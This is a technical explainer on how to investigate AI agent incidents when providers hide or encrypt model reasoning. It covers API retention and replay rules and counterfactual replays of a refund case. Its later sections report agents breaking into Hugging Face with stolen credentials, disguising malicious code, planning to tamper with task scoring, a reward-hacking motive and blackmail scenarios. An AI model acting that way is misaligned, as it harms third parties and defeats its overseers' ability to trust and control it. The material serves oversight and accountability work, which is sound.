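The log can show how much the model reasoned even when the reasoning text is missing. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens in each response, and Anthropic includes them in the output it bills for. In a sample response in OpenAI's June guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the developer could read only about a seventh of the output. If the count for the refund step were zero, the retailer would know that the step had no hidden reasoning to recover.

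An empty field is a less reliable sign of whether the model reasoned. On Claude, a reasoning block with no text usually means that the model reasoned and the API hid the text. No block appears when the model answers without reasoning. Gemini returns a signature even when the model has barely reasoned, so an investigator has to check the token count to see how much it reasoned.

### Which earlier reasoning does the model still receive?

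A turn starts with a user message and ends when the agent finishes its answer, which may take many tool calls. Within a turn, the harness normally sends the model's reasoning back to it with each tool result. When the user sends another message, some models still receive the reasoning from earlier turns, while others receive only the visible conversation.

| Model | Reasoning from earlier turns |
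|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, Fable and Mythos models | Kept by default |
| Earlier Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku models up to 4.5 | Dropped by default |
| GPT-5.6 family | Kept by default |
| OpenAI models released before GPT-5.6 | Dropped by default |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Can be kept, and each response reports the setting used |
| Open-weight models on Fireworks AI | Kept in "preserved" mode, dropped in "interleaved" mode |

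This can determine whether missing reasoning matters. Suppose the agent fetched the returns page, told the customer it was looking into the request, and issued the refund as its first action after the customer asked for an update. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the API would have removed all reasoning from before the customer's question, so *r* would be empty in the notation used earlier. The retailer could delete the passage from the page, check the agent's visible replies for any mention of it, and be confident that no hidden copy remained in the context. On Claude Opus 4.5, the earlier reasoning would still have been in the context and might have repeated the passage.

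If the customer had sent only one message, the whole run would have been a single turn. Both models would then have received their reasoning about the returns page when they decided on the refund.

A log can also contain reasoning that the model never received. *Responses API Context Management*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes an OpenAI tutorial explaining that the model wouldn't be shown reasoning items from an older turn even if the developer sent them. According to OpenAI's current guide, old items can likewise remain in a request without reaching the model. Each response now reports whether the model could use reasoning from all turns or only the current one, and a separate field can list the items that the API removed and why. An operator that logs both fields won't need an old copy of the documentation to work out what the model received.

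Changing the thinking setting or the model during a run can also remove reasoning. If the harness turns thinking on or off partway through a turn on Claude, the API may strip the existing reasoning without reporting an error. When a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, for instance, the API drops the earlier reasoning because the new model can't read it. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within the same family, such as GPT-5.6.

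Gemini's rules give the harness more influence over which reasoning the model gets back. Google Cloud asks developers to return the signatures from all previous responses, but Gemini 3 rejects a request only when a required signature from the current turn is missing. A harness that discarded older signatures would have kept working, and the model would have continued without that reasoning. An open-weight model can also lose earlier reasoning because of the harness. Fireworks AI tells developers who build their messages by hand to add the reasoning field explicitly. If a harness omitted it, the operator might have a complete log of reasoning that the model never got back.

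To reproduce the context, an investigator should start from the requests that the harness sent, with every block in its original place. If the provider still accepts the encrypted blocks and its rules haven't changed, it will keep or drop the same reasoning as in the original run. An investigator who tidies the history first may remove something that the model received.

### Why do providers withhold it?

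Anthropic's documentation gives the reason only as "preventing misuse". OpenAI gave a longer explanation in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1. It wanted to be able to monitor the model's reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. OpenAI argued that this would work only if it didn't train the model to make its reasoning comply with company policy or please users, because a model trained that way might write acceptable reasoning whatever it was going to do. But OpenAI didn't want to show users reasoning that it hadn't trained in this way. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

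The competitive concern is that a rival could train its own model on the reasoning, a form of distillation. OpenAI's current guide cites distillation as a reason for removing reasoning items when, for example, a developer tries to reuse them in another organisation. That rule applies to encrypted items and doesn't explain why the text is hidden, but removing the items and hiding the text both make the reasoning harder to copy.

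Withholding the reasoning makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for what an agent did. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. They begin with incidents from 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a police department. Encrypted reasoning is a less extreme problem than unmonitorable AI, because the provider can still read it. But the people affected by an incident can't read it, and the provider may be the company whose conduct is in question.

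The providers' reasons for withholding raw reasoning are stronger for ordinary API responses than for requests from investigators. A rival needs many transcripts to train a model, but an investigation may need only a few, which a confidentiality agreement could cover. Limited disclosure after an incident would also put much less pressure on a provider to make its models' reasoning presentable than showing it to every user would. OpenAI has already shown that this is practical by making such a disclosure to Greenblatt's investigation.

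Privacy is a harder objection to answer. Reasoning about a customer's request can repeat anything in it, such as medical details or trade secrets. If providers kept all reasoning in case someone later needed to investigate, they would also keep that information, and many business customers want them to keep less data.

### How long does the reasoning last, and who can obtain it?

Providers' retention rules cover prompts and outputs but don't make clear whether raw reasoning counts as output. Anthropic and OpenAI both bill for it as output, which suggests that it might, but they may classify it differently when deciding what to store.

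Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that, for most Claude models, the company does not retain prompts and outputs by default. Its help page *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says Anthropic will delete them within 30 days. Either way, an operator can't rely on Anthropic to have a copy a month later. Anthropic can keep content that its safety systems have flagged for up to two years, but those systems detect serious misuse, and a mistaken refund is unlikely to trigger them.

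The most capable Claude models have a stricter rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos models, beginning with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and requires Anthropic or the cloud platform to retain prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. This is meant to detect misuse that is visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in cases such as a safety flag, and the system logs each access. The page describes no way for customers to ask a reviewer to help explain an agent's behaviour.

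OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and stored responses for at least 30 days. Operators can continue from a stored response with its reasoning intact, so OpenAI must be keeping the reasoning in some form for as long as they can do this. Operators can also retrieve stored responses during that time, but without the raw reasoning. Responses that an operator has attached to a "conversation", a longer-lived record on OpenAI's servers, have no 30-day limit.

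These periods may be too short for the refund case. If the agent issued the refund in September and the complaint reached a manager in December, a 30-day copy would be gone. The encrypted block in the retailer's log might be the last copy of the reasoning. Anthropic's servers decrypt such blocks whenever a customer sends them back, so Anthropic could in principle decrypt one for an investigation, as long as it still had the key. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers this to customers in its documentation, but the possibility is a good reason for operators to save encrypted blocks that they can't read.

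Both companies are now giving customers control of some of the data used for monitoring. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the company's 30-day rule difficult to accept. Anthropic's new system can store the data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, and sends any safety alerts to the customer. OpenAI previewed its equivalent, Private Safety Processing, in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would receive a narrow safety signal without seeing the prompts or responses behind it.

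These systems could give an operator a longer record than the provider would have kept, but it is less clear whether they will help the operator understand an agent's reasoning. Anthropic calls the material it places in the customer's storage "Sealed Safety Data" and doesn't say whether this data includes raw reasoning or whether the customer can read it.

Outside auditors currently depend on the provider's cooperation, as Greenblatt's investigation did. The retention policies give regulators no special access either, though both companies reserve the right to keep data for longer when the law requires it. In 2025, for example, a US court in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Such an order can preserve only reasoning that the provider hasn't already deleted. If the only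 copy left is an encrypted block in the operator's log, a court would need the operator to hand it over and the provider to decrypt it.

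## Can encrypted reasoning be replayed without being read?

An operator can replay an encrypted reasoning block that they cannot read. If the operator sends the block back in its original place, the provider's server decrypts it and puts the reasoning back into the model's context. The retailer in the refund case could therefore restore *r* exactly without learning what it contains. This is enough to run an unedited control, as long as the provider still accepts the block.

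The retailer can't edit the reasoning in the block. If a developer adds text to the empty text field of a Claude reasoning block, Anthropic's server ignores it and rebuilds the reasoning from the signature. Developers may leave out reasoning from earlier turns, but they can't remove a block from between two they keep. An investigator can therefore restore the reasoning or leave out a stretch of it, but can't delete individual sentences within a block.

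A block may also contain more than the log shows. When a Claude model writes a progress update, the operator receives only a summary of a sentence or two. If the operator sends the block back, the model gets the full update. The retailer could search the summaries for the returns page and find nothing, even if a full update mentions it.

### What has to match?

According to *Preserved thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, a reasoning block can depend on the model, the account and the text before the block. That text includes the system prompt, the tool definitions and every earlier message, including tool results. Developers can always change what comes after the block, for example by adding new messages.

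Compatibility between models matters mainly when the original model is no longer available. Every Claude model can use blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those three lines. If the retailer's agent ran on Sonnet 4.5, a newer model could take over its reasoning and choose the next action, but this would show only what a different model does. Blocks from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 work only with those two models, so the reasoning in their logs will become unusable when Anthropic retires both, unless a later model can read it.

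Encrypted reasoning blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. The account is the customer's organisation on Anthropic's own API and the customer's AWS account on Amazon Bedrock. In any other account, the API drops the blocks without returning an error. If an outside investigator copied the retailer's log into a new account, the replay would look normal, but the model would lack its earlier reasoning.

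For many recent models, the API can also leave out reasoning blocks created by another account if that account is no longer in good standing. If a provider suspends an operator after a serious incident, an outsider replaying the operator's log might therefore lose the reasoning. Investigators should run replays in the operator's own account where they can, and request the replays before anyone closes the account.

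The account rule also protects privacy, since reasoning can contain private information. Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking*, which has the same title as the developer page, says the rule helps keep a shared or leaked transcript from exposing the reasoning inside it. Operators should still treat logs that contain encrypted items as confidential.

An operator can break the account rule by accident. LiteLLM's software distributes requests among models and accounts. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes how it spread single conversations across several OpenAI organisations or regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Follow-up requests failed because one organisation could not use another's encrypted items. A log from such a system needs to record which account served each request.

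Provider faults can also affect old blocks. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) warns that blocks from an eight-hour period on January 23, 2026 may still fail if a developer sends them to a cloud platform other than the one that produced them.

### Anthropic's preserved thinking

Anthropic's "preserved thinking" rules include a prefix check. When a request contains an old reasoning block, the API checks that everything before it (the prefix) is the same as when the model wrote the block. If the retailer deletes a passage from the returns page, every reasoning block after the page fails the check.

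By default, the API then rejects the whole request with an error. Developers can instead choose the "drop_block" setting, which removes the failing blocks and lets the request continue. The response lists the removed blocks, and the model acts without that reasoning.

The help-centre article from Anthropic sets out which accounts the check applies to:

| Model | Accounts subject to the prefix check | Do blocks work in an unlinked account? |
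|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All | No |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Created on or after August 31, 2026 | No |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Created on or after August 31, 2026 | Yes |

Anthropic's developer documentation also lists Mythos 5.1 as a covered model, but the article doesn't give an account date for it. Older models such as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have no prefix check.

Anthropic introduced the check to hinder distillation. It says distillation campaigns can use thousands of fake accounts and often alter the earlier turns of a conversation. It applied the check to new accounts first because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. Anthropic accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation, such as shortening a long one.

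An investigator's options can therefore depend on the age of an account. If the retailer opened its account in 2025 and ran the agent on Opus 5.5, it can still edit the returns page and send back the old reasoning, but an auditor who opened an account in October 2026 can't. OpenRouter, which passes requests to several providers, says enforcement for its customers depends on which provider serves the request.

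The check can also help an investigator find gaps in a log. If the retailer's unedited control passes, its system prompt, tool definitions and messages match what came before the model's last reasoning block. The newest tool result comes after that block, so the check doesn't cover it. An older account can turn the check on for a single request by specifying what should happen when a block fails it.

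If the control fails, the error message usually identifies what changed, such as the system prompt or the first message that differs. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* gives the example of a reminder that the harness adds to one request and removes from the next. Replaying a log that lacked the reminder would fail the same way, so the retailer would learn that part of the context was missing. A shorter error, which doesn't mention a different conversation, means the signature is damaged, for example because logging software cut it short.

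The prefix check makes missing tool results more serious. In the refund case, the retailer never stored the text of the returns page. If the agent ran on a model and account subject to the check, the retailer can't insert today's page and keep the reasoning that followed the original. It loses both the page and the reasoning from every later step. But if it finds an exact copy of what the tool returned, it can use the check to confirm the match.

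### How do OpenAI's and Google's rules differ?

OpenAI tells developers who send back reasoning items to preserve the history that produced them. Starting with GPT-6.2, its API removes a reasoning item if the developer has inserted or edited anything before it, even a tool result. With earlier OpenAI models, an investigator can edit the history and still send back the old reasoning.

Deleting a whole item without editing the others does not by itself cause OpenAI's API to remove later reasoning. The retailer could delete the entire page fetch, both the call and its result, and keep everything the model wrote afterwards. If it cut only the passage about refunds, it would lose the later reasoning. On a Claude model with the prefix check, either change would invalidate the later reasoning.

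GPT-6.2 and later models also check a "safety identifier", a code that an operator can attach to requests to distinguish its end users. Both requests must carry the same identifier or both must omit it. If the retailer normally sends a code for each customer but runs its replays under a test code, the API will remove the reasoning even though the text is identical. The retailer therefore needs to log the identifier along with the messages.

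An operator that used OpenAI's stored responses doesn't need to resend the history. It can continue from the response that requested the returns page and supply an edited version of the page as the result. The model keeps its earlier reasoning and chooses its next action after reading the edited page. This works only while OpenAI still has the stored response.

Google's latest rules, in the Korean version of its documentation on thought signatures (*사고 서명*), tie each signature to one conversation history, model and Google Cloud project. If a developer edits an earlier turn or changes the system instructions partway through, the service leaves the mismatched reasoning out of the context and answers anyway. Google also says signatures never expire, though they are of little use once no compatible model remains.

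Gemini can return an error when a signature is damaged or when a required signature from the current turn is missing, so an investigator can't simply delete the signatures to replay a turn without its reasoning. Google Cloud documents a placeholder for tool calls that never had a signature, but recommends it only as a last resort because it makes the model perform worse.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
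|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the reasoning edited | Error, or reasoning dropped if the developer chooses (covered models and accounts) | Reasoning removed (GPT-6.2 and later) | Reasoning left out |
| Different model | Dropped unless the new model can read it | Removed if the model is from another family or less capable | Left out unless the new model is compatible |
| Different account | Dropped (four models) | Removed if the organisation differs | Left out if the project is incompatible |
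| How the developer finds out | Error message or a list in the response | List in the response | The documentation describes no notice |

Anthropic's default is less convenient for developers but safer for an experiment, because an error stops the experiment. On Gemini, the retailer could edit the page, receive a normal answer and never notice that the model had lost its later reasoning. On OpenAI's models, the retailer would find out only if its software recorded the list of removed items.

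### Editing a three-step run

Suppose the retailer's agent has already looked up the order and then takes three more steps:

1. It writes some reasoning, *r*₁, and fetches the returns page.
2. It writes more reasoning, *r*₂, after reading the page and looks up how the customer paid.
3. It refunds the $480.

By step 3, the context contains *r*₁, the returns page, *r*₂ and the payment record, in that order. The effect of an edit on the reasoning depends on where the edited text comes in this sequence. Under a strict prefix check, the results are:

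| What the retailer edits | *r*₁ | *r*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record, the latest tool result | Valid | Valid |
| Returns page | Valid | Invalid |
| Customer's message or system prompt | Invalid | Invalid |

Editing the payment record is the simplest case. The model wrote both blocks before it saw the record, so they can't contain anything it learned from the record. The retailer can send both blocks back and compare the refund rate under the original record with the rate under the edited one. Any reasoning about the record will be new in each replay.

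If the retailer edits the returns page, *r*₂ becomes invalid. The retailer can drop *r*₂, keep the recorded payment lookup and let the model choose again at step 3. Or it can re-run the agent from the edit. The model then reads the edited page at step 2, writes new reasoning and chooses its own next call. The new reasoning comes after the edited page, so it passes the prefix check when the harness sends it back at step 3.

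A suspicious line in the system prompt is harder to test because it comes before everything else. After editing it, the retailer has to re-run the agent from the beginning and provide a response to every tool call it makes.

A developer can keep all the reasoning valid by adding a message at the end instead of editing the page. For example, the retailer could add a note that the refund passage was an error. But this would test whether the agent follows a correction, which it might do even if the passage had not caused its original decision.

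### What does each replay measure?

The passage on the returns page can influence the refund in several ways. The model may read it again at step 3. It may also have written about the passage in *r*₂, or looked up the payment method because it had already decided on a refund. The passage's total effect includes all these influences. Its direct effect is what remains when the investigator holds fixed the reasoning and actions that came after the page.

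Let *h* be the visible history and *h′* the same history without the passage. The direct effect is:

direct effect = M(refund | *p*, *h*, *r*) − M(refund | *p*, *h′*, *r*)

Both terms use the same *r*. It can be the recorded reasoning or that reasoning with *r*₂ missing, as long as the retailer uses the same version in both sets of replays. The first section's formula for testing the agent's explanation has this form. That formula measures the passage's whole influence only if the model wrote no reasoning and took no action between reading the page and deciding on the refund.

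To write the total effect, let *g* be the history up to and including the returns page, *a*₂ the call at step 2 and *o*₂ its result. The probability of a refund at step 3, when the agent re-runs from the page, is:

T(*g*) = Σ M(*r*₂, *a*₂ | *p*, *g*, *r*₁) · M(refund | *p*, *g*, *r*₁, *r*₂, *a*₂, *o*₂), summed over every possible *r*₂ and *a*₂

total effect = T(*g*) − T(*g′*)

Here *g′* is *g* without the passage. The page appears in both factors of T because it affects what the model does at step 2 and the model can read it again at step 3. The direct effect uses only the second factor. An agent that re-runs from the page might issue the refund earlier or later than step 3, so the retailer should count refunds over the rest of the run.

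Invented refund rates show how far the results can differ:

| What happens to *r*₂ | Original page | Passage removed | Difference | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in both | 70% | 65% | 5 points | Direct effect, given the recorded reasoning |
| Dropped from both | 60% | 25% | 35 points | Direct effect, with *r*₂ absent |
| Regenerated in both | 50% | 10% | 40 points | Total effect |

The retailer can use the total effect of 40 points to judge whether the passage made a refund more likely. The prefix check doesn't prevent this test. The main drawbacks are the extra model calls and the need to answer any new tool calls.

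Dropping *r*₂ needs no new tool results, so it is a useful fallback when the environment is no longer available. The model can still read the page at step 3 and reason about it again. But the payment lookup remains in the context and suggests that the agent was already preparing a refund, so some of the original page's influence can survive the edit. Removing part of the agent's normal reasoning may also make it behave differently in other ways.

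The API can make it easy to drop reasoning from only one set of replays. An unedited control passes the prefix check and keeps *r*₂, while the edited replay loses it. With the invented rates, the retailer would compare 70% with 25% and report a drop of 45 points. Ten of those points come from losing the reasoning (70% to 60%), and the other 35 come from removing the passage (60% to 25%). The retailer can fix this by removing *r*₂ from the control as well.

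When the agent re-runs from the edited page, the control also has to re-run from the original page instead of reusing the recorded *r*₂. In the example, the original page leads to a refund in 70% of replays with the recorded *r*₂ but in only 50% when the model writes *r*₂ again. Such a gap is plausible because the investigation began with a run that ended in a refund, so the recorded reasoning may have favoured a refund more than usual. Comparing the 10% rate with the 70% control would overstate the total effect by 20 points.

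### How can old reasoning mislead?

Suppose *r*₂ contains the sentence "The returns page allows refunds for 60 days, so this order qualifies." If the retailer removes the passage from the page but sends *r*₂ back, the model will probably issue the refund again, and the retailer might conclude that the page did not influence the decision.

This is how the refund rate could fall by only 5 points even though the passage's total effect is 40 points. A small test would probably miss a fall of that size. By the standard formula, the retailer would need about 1,400 replays of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%.

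When developers remove secrets, personal data or injected instructions from a conversation, Anthropic advises them to also remove every reasoning block after the first place that text appears, because a later block might still contain it.

Old reasoning could also exaggerate the effect of an edit. The model might notice that its reasoning cites a 60-day rule that is no longer on the page, suspect a mistake and pass the request to staff. The refund rate would then fall because of an inconsistency that could not have arisen if the rule had never been on the page.

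The prefix check hinders distillation, and it also prevents a mistake in the retailer's experiment, which is to delete text from the context but keep old reasoning that may repeat it. The retailer can still make this mistake on older Claude accounts with Opus 5.5, on OpenAI models before GPT-6.2, and on GPT-6.2 if the retailer deletes the whole page fetch. The retailer gets no warning in any of these cases.

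If the retailer plans to filter misleading passages out of web pages, keeping the old reasoning helps it test whether a filter just before the refund would work. A direct effect of 5 points suggests that this would be too late, because the agent has already written down what it needs, and that the filter would need to act before the agent first reads the page. The gap between 5 and 40 points doesn't measure exactly how much influence passed through *r*₂, since the passage and the reasoning may reinforce each other.

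Even with an open-weight model, the retailer could delete the sentence about the 60-day rule and still leave later sentences that depend on it without repeating it, such as a plan to look up the payment method. Re-running from the edited page avoids having to find every sentence that depends on the rule.

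## How much does a replay lose without the original reasoning?

The retailer can't always send the original reasoning back. Its logging software may have thrown the encrypted blocks away, or the provider may drop them because the retailer edited the returns page that came before them. The retailer can then leave the reasoning out, paste in a summary of it, or have the model reason again, but each option changes what the replay measures.

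### Leaving the reasoning out

Most of the evidence on missing reasoning comes from developers who wanted better benchmark scores. The Chinese AI company MiniMax (2025) tested its open-weight model M2 on five agent benchmarks, with and without the reasoning from earlier steps in the context. M2 scored higher on all five with the reasoning.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
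|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software issues) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| Tau² (simulated customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |

MiniMax doesn't report the number of runs or margins of error. Chance could explain the gap on SWE-Bench Verified, where Bjarnason and colleagues found differences of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs of the same setup. The gap on Tau², the benchmark closest to the refund case, is much larger. A coding agent may lose less because it can reread its files and test results, but MiniMax didn't test this.

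The loss also depends on the model. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 scored 5% better on TAUBench, an earlier customer-service benchmark, when it kept its reasoning. Keeping its reasoning raised M2's score on Tau² by 36%. The two benchmarks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the retailer can't use an estimate from another model.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a larger score change. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and it scored 13.3% on the public games. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the harness's method of handling long histories, which had been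 to cut off the oldest messages. Because OpenAI reports no score for either change alone, we can't tell how much of the 25-point gain came from keeping the reasoning.

The model's behaviour changed along with its score. Without its earlier reasoning, it had to interpret the game from scratch at every turn and spent a long time on each action. With both changes in place, it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Anthropic similarly warns that dropping reasoning blocks can greatly increase how many tokens a Claude model writes. An agent without its earlier reasoning seems to rebuild some of it before acting, so a replay without *r* partly replaces the original reasoning with new reasoning.

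OpenAI's staff were puzzled by the low scores until they found the cause, and they had already made the same discovery about other benchmarks. An investigator who replays someone else's log could easily mistake confusion caused by the missing reasoning for the fault that caused the incident.

Benchmark scores are still a crude guide to whether a particular action would change. M2's two scores on SWE-Bench Verified differ by 2.2 points, but the sets of tasks it solved may differ by more. The scores are consistent with anywhere from about 2 to 63 of every 100 tasks turning out differently.

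The retailer can get a better estimate from its own agent. If it still has the encrypted reasoning blocks, it can run the unedited control with and without them and compare the refund rates. If the blocks are gone, it can run a copy of the agent on test orders, log everything, and make the same comparison. If the rates differ greatly, replays without the reasoning can't show how likely the original refund was. They could still show whether the passage on the returns page matters to an agent without its earlier reasoning, as long as that reasoning is missing from both the edited and unedited replays.

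Leaving the reasoning out of a replay is correct if the original agent's earlier reasoning was never passed back to it either. MiniMax published its figures because many users of M2 were not passing the reasoning back. It mainly blamed OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, which many other companies copy and which had no way to pass reasoning back to the model.

### Pasting in a summary

A readable summary, if the log contains one, is an imperfect substitute for the original reasoning. It leaves things out, and if the retailer adds it to the context as a message, the model may treat it differently from its own reasoning.

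The second problem would remain even if the summary were perfect. In experiments that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models were more likely to correct a false statement when it appeared in a message than when the same words appeared in their own reasoning. For example, the missing reasoning might wrongly say that the returns page allows refunds for 60 days. An agent that gets this back as its own reasoning may act on it. If the retailer pastes the same sentence into a message, the agent may check it against the 30-day policy and pass the request to staff, which would lower the refund rate even though the wording hadn't changed.

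Pakhomov and Nijkamp classify inserting a summary, like inserting a deliberate error, as a "counterfactual injection". That seems right, because the original agent never received the summary, so a replay that includes one tests the effect of adding it.

Little published work seems to measure what the providers' reasoning summaries omit. The best evidence on how models summarise other models' behaviour comes from the Hugging Face investigation. Greenblatt and two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They could compare some of its accounts with the originals.

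In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a label that made it look like a harmless diagnostic test. GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first account may have overstated the behaviour's seriousness, because other agents had approved the submission. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was describing. It was summarising whole runs for investigators. A provider's summariser has different instructions, but it could make the same mistake.

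Human paraphrases had problems too. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty passages of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others and marked the parts they weren't sure they understood. They left out one passage because a paraphrase would have suggested more precision than they had. The agents' reasoning was often a string of fragments, such as "Need decide … Team asks test." Turning those fragments into a fluent sentence requires adding connections that the original may not contain.

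A summary of the reasoning can also leave out numbers. One agent had planned to leave behind a script that would tamper with the scoring of its task. It put the chance that this would help at under 5% and the risk of spoiling its own result at perhaps over 20%, and removed the script minutes before it finished. An investigator who read only that the agent considered the plan too risky would know why it removed the script but not how close the decision was, which matters when choosing what to change in a replay.

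A summary is more useful for suggesting what to test. If it mentions the returns page, the retailer has a good reason to start there, but the full reasoning may mention the page even when the summary doesn't.

The retailer could measure the loss on an open-weight model, where it has the raw reasoning, by continuing the same runs with that reasoning, with a summary and with neither. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a similar experiment by Min and colleagues on summaries of an agent's history. The experiment compared continuations from 590 points where software had condensed the history, with three to five samples of each version.

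### Letting the model reason again

The retailer can also return to a point before the missing reasoning and let the model write it again. Doing this many times produces different reasoning the model could have written in that situation, along with the action that followed each version.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues developed a version of this method in *Thought Anchors* (2025). They studied models solving maths problems and wanted to know which sentences of the reasoning mattered most to the answer. For each sentence, they cut the reasoning off just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations in which the next sentence meant something different from the original, and compared their final answers with those from continuations that kept the original sentence. For a sentence *S* in the refund agent's reasoning, the same comparison would be:

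importance of *S* = P(refund | reasoning up to and including *S*) − P(refund | reasoning up to *S*, then a sentence with a different meaning)

Sentences that made a plan, or that expressed doubt and revisited earlier work, tended to have the largest effects, while those that carried out a calculation mattered less. This suggests that the decisive sentence behind a refund could be an early one, such as "I should check how to refund this", well before any statement about the policy.

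The method needs the raw reasoning text and a model that can continue it from partway through. Hosted models that return encrypted reasoning provide neither, so the retailer can only restart at the beginning of a step.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to agents' decisions. In one scenario, a model that works with a company's e-mail can resort to blackmail, and its reasoning sometimes contains sentences about its own survival. Resampling those sentences had little effect on the rate of blackmail. An investigator who read only the raw text might have reported self-preservation as the cause.

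The researchers found that models often wrote a removed idea again later in the same reasoning, so a single deletion could make an important sentence look irrelevant. They had to keep resampling until the idea stayed out. They also studied hints that changed a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Such a hint influenced the reasoning a little at a time, and the influence persisted after they removed it. The passage on the returns page could have shaped the agent's reasoning in the same way, and the retailer wouldn't find that influence by searching for the words "60 days".

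#### What does the spread say about the original?

Fresh reasoning can't recover the original text, but it can show which kinds of reasoning were likely. The original action helps to narrow them down. If *z* is the reasoning and *a* the action that followed it in context *c*, Bayes' rule gives:

P(*z* | *c*, *a*) = M(*z* | *c*) · M(*a* | *c*, *z*) / M(*a* | *c*)

A line of reasoning is therefore a good candidate if the model often writes it and it often leads to the recorded action.

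Suppose the refund agent ran on an open-weight model, but the retailer failed to log its reasoning. The retailer runs the agent again 100 times from the moment it received the returns page, and reads what it writes each time. These numbers are invented:

| New reasoning | Refund | No refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the 60-day rule | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Doesn't cite it | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

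Only 40% of the new reasonings cite the rule. But the original run ended in a refund, and 36 of the 50 new runs that ended in a refund cite the rule, so there is about a 72% chance that the original reasoning cited it too. According to the log, the original agent also looked up how the customer had paid before it issued the refund. If 40 of the 50 refund runs did the same, and 34 of those 40 cite the rule, the estimate rises to 85%.

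This estimates what the agent wrote but doesn't establish why it acted. Runs that cite the rule end in a refund 90% of the time, compared with 23% for the others, but the model may have already been inclined to refund and cited the rule as support. To find out, the retailer still has to remove the passage and run the agent again.

Resampling is also weak when the original run was unusual, as is often the case in investigations. If an idea appears in none of 100 new reasonings, its true rate could still be about 3%. On a hosted model, the provider hides the new reasoning too, so the retailer can count the refunds but can read at most a summary of what led to each one.

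### What did raw reasoning show in the Hugging Face case?

The retailer can run the model but can't read its reasoning. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had raw reasoning from OpenAI, but couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could therefore read the agents' stated reasons, but couldn't change anything and see whether the agents acted differently.

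The attack began in July 2026 with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Around 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

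According to Greenblatt, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. They already knew how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Without their reasoning, they would seem to have been stealing answers, because they broke into the company and downloaded private files related to tests like theirs.

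The belief was false, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Their attack on Hugging Face would not have revealed this misunderstanding, but their messages to one another mentioned a strict scorer. A complete log of those messages might therefore have led investigators to the same motive without the raw reasoning.

The evidence on motive also has weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the investigators didn't have time to check its classifications in detail. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or in records of other agents' runs in 89, so most agents had both. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents and the solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's report emphasizes the solutions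 instead, describing the attack as an attempt to find or steal them. Both reports drew on raw reasoning from the same incident, so having the reasoning did not lead to one agreed account of the motive.

It could have helped to tell the agents that nobody would check how they got the flag, and then count how many still joined the attack. Investigators couldn't run this experiment because they didn't have the model.

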